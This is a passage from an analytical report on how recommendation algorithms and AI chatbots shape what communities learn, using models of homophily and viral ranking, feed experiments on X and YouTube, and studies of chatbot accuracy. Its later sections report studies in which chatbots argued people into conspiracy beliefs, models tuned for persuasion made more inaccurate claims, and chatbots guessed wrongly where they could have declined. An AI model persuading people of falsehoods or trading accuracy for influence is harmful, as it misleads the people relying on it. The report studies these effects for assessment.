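To test whether people use their own evidence, an assessor can give them a private signal that conflicts with the crowd or the chatbot and record how many act on it. Suppose 60 of 100 residents follow a test strip that contradicts the chatbot when they haven't seen its answer, but only 15 do when they have. Seeing the answer has removed three quarters of the contrary evidence that would otherwise have shown in people's choices. Ignoring the strip may be sensible for each resident if the chatbot is much more accurate. The assessor should also check whether residents tell anyone what their strips showed, because evidence they report can help others even if they don't act on it.

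To test whether people still gather evidence, the assessor can count first-hand observations in places or on topics with and without the AI system. The next step is to work out whether the remaining supply is enough. Suppose a well's nitrate level changes by typically 5 milligrams a year, each strip has an independent error of typically 20 milligrams, and residents pool their readings perfectly. With $N$ tests a year, the error variance $P$ after each year's tests settles where:

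$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P+25} + \frac{N}{400}$$

This is the model's equation for general knowledge, applied to a single well. The last column below again assumes a bell curve and a true level of 44 milligrams.

| Tests per year | Typical error of the pooled estimate (milligrams) | Chance of wrongly calling the well unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15% |
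| 1 | 9.4 | 26% |

If a chatbot leads residents to cut their testing from 100 strips a year to 25, the error less than doubles, and the town would hardly notice for most wells. A further cut to five would be a serious problem for any well near the limit. If testing stops altogether, the error variance grows by 25 every year, and the chatbot's answers will also go out of date unless it gets new readings from elsewhere.

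## Testing what feeds and recommendations select

People who post honestly and keep testing their wells can still end up wrong if a ranker determines which evidence reaches whom. A ranker can mislead them by reducing the links between groups, so that what one group knows takes longer to reach another. It can also make what people see depend on what they already believe, or on what they and others click.

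Suppose an app shows each resident ten posts about the well, eight of which agree with what that resident already suspects. The resident would see the same split whether or not the water was safe, so the posts are no evidence either way. But a resident who treats each post as the result of a separate test strip that is right 70% of the time will count six more results for their suspicion than against it, and become 99.4% sure they are right. A neighbour who suspects the opposite will become just as sure of that.

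### Homophily and the speed of learning

Golub and Jackson, in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, work out how much thinner links slow DeGroot learners down. In the simplest case, a population consists of $m$ groups of equal size. Two members of the same group are linked with probability $p_s$, and members of different groups with probability $p_d$. If $p$ is the average of these probabilities over all pairs, homophily is:

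$$h = \frac{p_s - p_d}{m\,p}$$

It is 0 when people ignore group membership and 1 when they link only to their own group. In a large, well-connected network of $n$ people, the number of rounds needed to come close to consensus is, to within a factor of two:

$$\frac{\log n}{\log(1/h)}$$

For 10,000 people, this gives about 6 rounds when $h$ is 0.2, 41 when it is 0.8 and 180 when it is 0.95. With two groups, the difference between their average beliefs shrinks to $h$ times its size each round.

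Giving everyone twice as many links doesn't help if the mix of links stays the same, because people then average more neighbours with the same spread of views. But when people pass on news the first time they hear it, its speed depends on the number of links and hardly at all on homophily. A false alarm about the well can therefore cross a divided town quickly, while the evidence against it spreads slowly.

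Slow learning does the most harm when people have to decide before it finishes. In a voting example adapted from Golub and Jackson, 60% of a town's residents live on the hill and 40% by the river. Overall, 55% of residents have a correct strip reading, but only 40% of those on the hill do, compared with 77.5% by the river. The right answer wins if everyone votes immediately, but if they talk first, the hill residents mostly hear each other, settle on the wrong answer and outvote the rest.

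| Homophily ($h$) | Attention the hill gives the river | Rounds of talk before the vote comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 22 |

Rankers may cause only a small part of this. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) cites a 2015 analysis of Facebook, which found that the ranking algorithm reduced people's exposure to opposing views by 5–8%, while their own choices reduced it by 15–20%. Suppose two equal groups would otherwise give each other 20% of their attention. Cutting that attention by 8% lengthens the time to agreement by about 11%, and cutting it by 20% lengthens the time by about a third. The Facebook figures are old, though, and a ranker can have a larger effect if it also influences whom people follow.

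In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people learn about a risky option from others who have tried it. More homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, can help a group learn if its members try the option often, but a group whose members rarely try it learns less and may settle on the safe option.

### When popular posts get more attention

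Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, model what happens when a feed favours posts that many people have shared. The question has two possible answers, and people arrive one at a time. Each person does three things:

1. They post a new piece of evidence, which is right with probability $q$ and starts with a popularity score of 1.
2. They see a feed of $K$ earlier posts. The platform picks each one by popularity with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise at random.
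3. They endorse $C$ of those posts, trying to choose ones that are right, and each endorsement adds 1 to a post's score.

Let $x$ be the share of all popularity that belongs to correct posts. The chance that any post in the feed is correct is then:

$$a = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)q$$

In their main example, $q$ is 0.55, people see seven posts and endorse three. Suppose people endorse posts on whichever side has the majority in their feed. Each arrival adds four points of popularity, one for the new post and three for the endorsements. The expected share of these points that goes to correct posts is:

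$$\phi(x) = \frac{q + 3\,M(a)}{4}$$

Here $M(a)$ is the chance that at least four of the seven posts are correct. Correct posts gain popularity when $\phi(x) > x$ and lose it when $\phi(x) < x$. The process settles where $\phi(x) = x$.

When the feed depends entirely on popularity ($\lambda = 1$), there are two such resting points. Correct posts' share of the popularity tends to rise to 88% if it starts above about 48%, and to fall to 15% if it starts below. Chance can push the share across that threshold early on, when there are few posts, but this becomes very unlikely later. The table gives the results for other values of $\lambda$.

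| Weight on popularity ($\lambda$) | Correct posts in the feed, good outcome | Feeds with a correct majority, good outcome | Correct posts in the feed, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 61% | no bad outcome |
| 0.3 | 57% | 66% | no bad outcome |
| 0.6 | 69% | 86% | no bad outcome |
| 0.75 | 78% | 95% | no bad outcome |
| 0.9 | 84% | 99% | 20% |
| 1 | 88% | 99.5% | 15% |

Giving popularity some weight is very helpful, because a popular post reflects the judgement of many earlier readers. But when the weight reaches about 0.76, a second, misleading outcome becomes possible. The population has a real chance of ending up there, so average accuracy drops suddenly. A platform that gradually increased the weight would see steady improvement until just before the drop.

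In the bad outcome, most new posts are still correct, but few people see them. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' model, a steady flow of new evidence eventually corrects everyone, but here the ranker can keep that evidence from reaching anyone else.

The people in the model are also rational and know how the feed works. They still get stuck because they can't tell which outcome they are in. The last two rows of the table assume that they keep following the majority, but at high $\lambda$ rational people rely more on their own evidence. Dasaratha and He allowed for this in simulations with feeds of six, eight and ten posts. Above the critical weight, the population still reached the misleading outcome at least 22% of the time. In that outcome, people gave the truth an average probability of less than 38% after seeing their feeds.

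A platform can make the chance of a misleading outcome arbitrarily small by showing posts at random until enough independent evidence has built up, and only then ranking them by popularity.

### Why a platform might separate people

Dasaratha and He take the ranking rule as given. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, ask which rule a platform would choose to maximise engagement. An article passes from user to user, and each can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it. Users enjoy having their posts reshared but don't want to be called out for spreading falsehoods. The platform decides who is likely to see whose posts.

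The platform does best by keeping like-minded people together when an article is unreliable and mixing everyone when it is reliable. As a simplified illustration, suppose supporters of an unreliable article's message pass it on 80% of the time and opponents 20% of the time. In an evenly mixed chain of readers, the article reaches two people on average before somebody stops it, compared with five in a chain of supporters only. A reliable article that everyone passes on 80% of the time reaches five people on average in either chain, so separating readers gains nothing and only limits how far the article could spread.

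The model therefore connects selection by engagement with thin links. It predicts the most separation when society is polarised and articles are divisive, which is also when people most need to hear objections. But it describes an incentive, and a platform may have reasons to act differently, such as advertisers who dislike misinformation. We can't use the model to determine how much separation any real platform produces.

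### Simulating opinions with a recommender

Many researchers simulate feeds with models of *opinion dynamics*, which describe how people's opinions change as they encounter other opinions. In a typical model, a recommender chooses what each person sees, people update their opinions, the recommender adjusts to the new opinions or clicks, and the cycle repeats. The results depend heavily on the rule by which people update their opinions.

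One common rule makes people stubborn. In a variant that Golub and Jackson also analyse, everyone keeps some weight on their starting belief:

$$b(t) = (1-\alpha)\,b(0) + \alpha\,T\,b(t-1)$$

Here $b(t)$ is the list of everyone's beliefs in round $t$, $T$ is the listening matrix, and $\alpha$ is the weight people give to what they hear. Two equal groups no longer reach agreement, and the difference between their beliefs settles at $(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha h)$ times its original size. If the beliefs of two streets start 20 milligrams apart and $\alpha$ is 0.8, they end up 4 milligrams apart with no homophily, 11 apart when $h$ is 0.8 and 17 apart when it is 0.95. A recommender that raises homophily can therefore leave groups in permanent disagreement instead of only delaying their agreement.

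Under another rule, limited confidence, people ignore opinions too far from their own. Suppose five residents estimate the nitrate level at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and in each round they all move to the average of the estimates within 10 of their own, including their own. All five agree on 50 after six rounds. If the feed stops showing the middle resident's posts to the others, perhaps because moderate posts get few replies, two residents get stuck at 35, one at 50 and two at 65.

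A third possibility is that seeing opposing views pushes people further from them. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) models both attraction, where people move toward the views they see, and repulsion, where they move away. In the model, more varied feeds reduce division when attraction dominates but can increase it when repulsion does. The paper compares the repulsion case with a field experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after a month of seeing opposing views, though Democrats showed no significant change. But none of the model's parameters come from data, and researchers disagree about whether repulsion is common.

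The evidence for these models is mixed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes experiments in which people became more extreme after talking in like-minded groups, as many models predict. On Facebook, however, showing people less content from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation. These models are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter and what to measure. I would not rely on one to forecast the effect of a ranking change unless someone had estimated its updating rule on similar users.

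### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with American users of the social network X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

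| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Neither switch had a clear effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

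The figures in the first column are imprecise because they come from only 1,206 people, and from fewer still for the accounts they followed. The 95% interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Also, the fact that one effect is significant and the other isn't doesn't prove that the two differ. The researchers' index of all the policy and news questions is a better check. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations when they switched the algorithm on. If the algorithm affected both groups equally, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 when they switched it off, but it rose by 0.02. That discrepancy is about 2.9 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. For the Trump question alone, the discrepancy is only about 1.6 standard errors.

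The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. After switching to the algorithmic feed, people followed more conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they later switched back. Gauthier and colleagues checked what these people's chronological feeds would contain, using a small subsample. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

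People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been more open to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups could differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The asymmetry may also explain an older result. During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This greatly changed what they saw but didn't detectably change their attitudes. Most of these users had probably had an algorithmic feed for years, so the experiment is comparable to switching the algorithm off on X, which also had no effect.

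Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. These are good reasons not to treat the 2020 result as evidence that feeds have no influence. But they don't show that Facebook's algorithm had the same effect as X's, because nobody in the 2020 experiment switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. The two platforms also differed in their owners, users and content.

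### Video recommendations

YouTube's recommendations seem to have small short-term effects on attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four agreed with the video they had just seen, while for others two agreed and two disagreed.

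The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment.

The slant of the first video did influence moderates, so the experiments could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again found little effect. YouTube's real recommendations instead tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

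But people spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, and they couldn't subscribe to channels and return to them over several weeks. If a recommender's lasting effect comes from the accounts people follow, as it does on X, this design would miss most of it.

Evidence on TikTok comes mainly from audits, in which researchers record what the app shows to different accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes conflicting results. In one audit, TikTok moved users towards far-right content they hadn't looked for. Other researchers have found that recommenders favour popular, mainstream material. In an audit from the 2024 US election, new accounts got more right-leaning content, while established ones got more of whatever they already favoured. So an audit's results can depend on whether researchers use new accounts or real people's.

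### What engagement ranking promotes

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The mix of sources was also different:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
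| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The fall in news posts may matter more for social learning than the political slant, since news outlets do much of the first-hand reporting. But a feed with fewer news posts could still contain the most important ones, and the researchers didn't check whether posts were true.

X's ranking also seems to reward anger. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on an audit, published in PNAS, of 715 American users' feeds. The algorithm tended to promote posts that made people angry, partly because angry people reply and replies make a post more visible. The effect was stronger for Democrats. A post that angers people can be accurate, such as a correct warning about a contaminated well. The risk to learning is that the number of replies depends on how a post makes people feel and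 not on how good its evidence is.

Ranking can also change what people write. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that creators learn which posts spread and produce more of them, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that gives individual users different feeds can't detect this, because all the feeds draw on the same pool of posts.

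### Knowledge and false beliefs

Most of these experiments measured attitudes rather than accuracy. The few results on knowledge are less alarming, and one suggests that reshared posts can inform people. In that experiment, another of the 2020 studies with Meta, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. The participants' knowledge of the news fell, though their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

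Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and others with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the recommender led people to watch more news, and more balanced news, but did not detectably change their attitudes or improve the accuracy of their beliefs.

These results don't show that feeds are harmless to learning, because general knowledge questions mostly cover facts that people can also get from television or friends. A feed is likely to matter more for questions that few other sources cover, such as whether a local well is safe, but experiments on large platforms have rarely included such questions.

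### Logs and tests

An assessor can learn a lot from a platform's logs, provided that they include posts the ranker didn't show.

| Log data | What it allows an assessor to calculate |
|---|---|
| Every post eligible for each feed, shown or not | Whether the ranker favours correct or incorrect posts |
| Posts shown, with their position and time | How much attention each group gives the others |
| Clicks, replies and shares, with their times | How much weight the ranker gives to popularity |
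| New follows, and whether a recommendation led to them | Lasting changes to the network |
| Users' own estimates of a checkable fact, over time | Whether beliefs approach the truth |

The simplest test for thin links uses repeated surveys. In Golub and Jackson's model, the difference between two groups' average beliefs shrinks to the same fraction $h$ of its previous value in every period, so its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope $\log h$. They mention polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed it did. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41% and 7%.

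The difference fell from 38 points to 34, or by about 0.7% a month. At that rate it would take more than eight years to halve. Two polls are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a longer series can show whether people are learning slowly or holding on to their starting beliefs. If the difference levels off instead of continuing to shrink by the same percentage each month, they are probably holding on to those beliefs, and more contact between the groups won't fully remove the difference.

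The assessor can take a question whose answer is known and compare the posts people saw with those they could have seen. Suppose 60% of the eligible posts about whether the well water is safe are correct, but only 45% of those in people's feeds are. The ranker is making the evidence worse, and a typical reader will see more wrong posts than right ones. If "safe" posts make up 80% of what residents who think the water is safe see, but only 35% of what doubters see, the feed is also matching people's beliefs. The assessor should repeat the comparison using only posts from accounts each person follows, to separate the ranker's effect from that of people's choices about whom to follow.

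Filling a few places in every feed with randomly chosen posts makes these comparisons more reliable, because it shows how people respond to posts the ranker would have hidden.

A platform can test for the misleading outcomes in Dasaratha and He's model by dividing users into separate clusters and letting each discuss the same new question, starting from equally good evidence. If the most popular answer is right in eight clusters and wrong in two, the ranker can lock in early mistakes. Even without an experiment, the platform may find a warning sign in its logs. In the model's misleading outcome, wrong posts are a minority of all posts but are overrepresented among the most popular.

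Tests of the whole feed should switch the algorithm on as well as off. New users are especially useful, because a recommender hasn't yet influenced whom they follow. After the trial, the assessor should put everyone on the same feed for a few weeks and check whether the two groups still see different posts. The assessor should also randomise clusters of users where possible and ask participants about facts.

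Outsiders without access to logs can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, as Gauthier and colleagues did, or compare what several accounts see. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) compares accounts by how much their sets of visible comments overlap and how differently the comments are ordered. If two accounts each see 20 comments and 15 appear for both, they see 25 different comments in total, so the distance between the sets is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. The assessor should compare this with the distance between two accounts with identical histories, since feeds also vary by chance.

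*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how independent researchers can run their own recommender on an open network such as Bluesky and randomise what real users see. Bluesky's users may differ from those of larger platforms, so the results may not apply to those platforms.

*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default, which could provide another test. If the asymmetry seen on X holds elsewhere, existing users' attitudes may hardly change, because they will keep following the accounts that algorithms led them to. An evaluation should therefore track people who join after the change separately and compare them with new users in a similar country that keeps algorithmic feeds.

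## Testing whether chatbot answers are accurate and move beliefs toward the truth

A chatbot writes its own answers, so it can introduce errors that nobody else has made, whereas a ranker can only choose among existing posts. An assessor needs to know how often a chatbot introduces such errors, and whether people believe its correct answers and doubt its wrong ones, because the benefit or harm of an answer depends largely on whether people believe it.

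### How often the answers are right

Published failure rates for the main chatbots range from under 10% to 90%, mainly because the tests ask different questions and define errors differently.

One of the lowest comes from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) by NPR, the American public radio network. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the narrative was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

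NPR checked whether each chatbot answer about foreign propaganda narratives began correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%).

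Neither figure measures the share of users who would be misled. A search page failed only if all the relevant links on it repeated the falsehood, so a page could pass and still mislead someone who clicked the wrong link. A muddled chatbot answer can mislead people too. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

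The chatbots' lead over search is also uncertain. There were 12 chatbot answers about each narrative, and some narratives are probably harder than others. If failures on the same narrative have a correlation of 0.3, the 180 answers provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The search results also include results from Yandex, a Russian search engine that few Americans would use instead of a chatbot.

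The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the narratives, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. The summaries matter because many people see them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen AI answers in a search engine in the past week.

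*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with a significant problem in 45% of answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to choose 30 questions that audiences had asked. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

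However, only 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), so a correct answer with no link to a source could count as a failure. The prompts asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and the request may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The answers were also rated by journalists from the broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences.

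In an earlier round that the BBC ran alone, 51% of its answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later round. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 2025 results, which describe models that are now well over a year old.

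In a newer test, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is a strict standard for long answers. If each answer makes ten factual claims and each claim has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of answers will contain an error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, it failed 90% of the election answers.

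| Test | Source of the questions | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Foreign state propaganda | Wrong from beginning to end | 7% |
| NPR, same answers | Foreign state propaganda | Anything less than a full debunking | about 25% |
| EBU | Audiences' questions | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| EBU, same answers | Audiences' questions | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
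| Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, same answers | Elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The choice of definition more than triples the error rate in NPR's test and more than doubles it in the other two. An assessor should therefore choose the definition to suit the decision. A wrong conclusion matters far more than a missing link to someone deciding whether to drink the water, but a journalist who has to check the answer needs the link.

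### Breaking news and smaller languages

Averages also hide large differences between questions. The EBU's journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on claims that were still spreading. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Of the 33 made before publication, 27 involved pictures or video, such as a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

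Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its results don't give an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its public website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These are reasonable objections to using the results to measure what most people see.

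In the second round of questions, after the fact check was online, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly. But five other errors persisted, and Grok made a new one, denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Abu-Fadel describes similar results from Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had. Chatbots therefore seem to depend on people checking claims first-hand, which people might do less if they rely on chatbots.

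A test that uses questions from old fact checks will miss this problem. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* acknowledges this limitation in the study it describes, where most of the claims were older than the test.

Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of the English answers and 33% of the Mandarin ones, though three of them did worse in English. For claims about Taiwan, the figures were higher, at 33% and 38%, probably because few outlets elsewhere report Taiwan's local news.

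Chatbots can give inaccurate answers even in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, such as Mandarin, if reliable reporting in it is scarce. The evidence for smaller languages is weaker. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40% across the EBU's broadcasters, but each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and some may have been stricter than others.

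Suppose 90% of the questions a town's residents ask a chatbot are about well-covered topics, on which it is right 95% of the time, and the rest are about local news, such as the town's water, on which it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%. Reporting only this number would hide the chatbot's poor accuracy on local news, which is no better than guessing when the questions are yes-or-no.

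### Guessing and declining to answer

A chatbot that has no good evidence can guess or decline to answer. The difference matters for social learning, because someone who gets no answer still has their own evidence and can ask somebody else.

Chatbots now refuse to answer less often, declining 0.5% of questions in the EBU's study compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that this change, together with web access, made chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more misinformation.

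Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the firm's own set of factual questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

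These rates measure how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it doesn't get right, so they differ from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and answers 59% of the rest wrongly. It gives a wrong answer to 5.9% of all questions. Another model answers 50% correctly and 11% of the rest wrongly, so it gives a wrong answer to 5.5%. The two mislead people about equally often, but the second leaves 44.5% of questions unanswered, compared with 4.1% for the first.

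Some tests count a refusal as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics Beijing considers sensitive. Refusing to answer fails to inform people, but it is different from telling them something false, so an assessor should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

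### What conversations do to beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made many researchers more optimistic about chatbots. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

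Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, apply the approach to conspiracy theories about events that are still developing. This is harder because a model's training data may contain nothing about the event.

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers had the model argue for the side with the better evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested what happens when a model argues for the other side. GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory in some conversations and against it in others, and on average the first kind of conversation raised belief about as much as the second lowered it. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, could do this too.

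The truth had some advantage. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, belief shifted by 40 points or more (out of 100) in 16% of people, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A later conversation that corrected the false claims could reverse the effect of arguing for a theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

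If a chatbot is about equally persuasive on either side, its effect on public knowledge depends on how often it takes the right one. Suppose a conversation moves people $d$ points towards the chatbot's answer, and the answer is right a share $a$ of the time. The average movement towards the truth is:

$$a\,d-(1-a)\,d=(2a-1)\,d$$

Suppose a chatbot's answer moves people's beliefs 10 points towards what it says, whether it is right or wrong ($d=10$). A chatbot that is right 93% of the time then moves people 8.6 points towards the truth on average. The gain falls to 5.2 points at 76% accuracy and to zero at 50%.

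Making a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual had smaller effects.

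The methods that made the models more persuasive got them to make more factual claims, but also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, people's agreement with the model's position rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of well-supported ones, so these results don't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

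Most of these results concern political attitudes, but they show why an assessor can't treat a large change in belief as a sign of learning. A company that trained its chatbot on how convincing users found it could make it more influential and less accurate.

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested this case in randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the chatbot group improved about as much as the web search group.

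This is the most reassuring result about chatbots, because web search is what many people would otherwise use. But the issues were well covered, so it is weaker evidence about breaking or local news. The trials also compared individuals, so they can't show whether the chatbot users' mistakes were more alike than those of people who found their own sources.

### Whether people can tell which answers to trust

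Users mostly trust what chatbots tell them. In the survey that Simon describes, 75% of people who asked AI for facts trusted it, as did 76% of those who wanted advice and 72% of those who got news from it. But only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited speed and ease. In the Reuters Institute's larger survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of people who didn't use them. People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so the survey doesn't show that using chatbots builds trust.

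High trust is sensible if the answers are usually right. Trust that hardly changes from one use to another is more worrying, because the EBU found that problems were about five times as common for some news questions as for others. The survey didn't ask people about particular answers, so they may still be more careful with some questions than with others.

We can easily calculate how much it helps people to tell good answers from bad. Suppose one group of residents accepts 75% of a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, and another accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Residents who reject an answer use their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the chatbot is right.

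| | Chatbot right 95% of the time | Right 80% | Right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Residents accept 75% of all answers | 89% | 78% | 55% |
| Residents accept mostly right answers | 95% | 87% | 73% |

Residents who can't tell the difference benefit from the chatbot on easy questions but are badly hurt by it on hard ones. Residents who can tell the difference benefit even when the chatbot is right only half the time, because they use it as a second opinion.

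An experiment with an early model suggests that AI fact checks don't automatically help people judge what is true. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) showed people political headlines with a model's verdict on each. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but readers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. It labelled some true headlines as false, and people believed those less. Fact checks written by humans did help. Current models are much more accurate, so the same experiment might give better results today.

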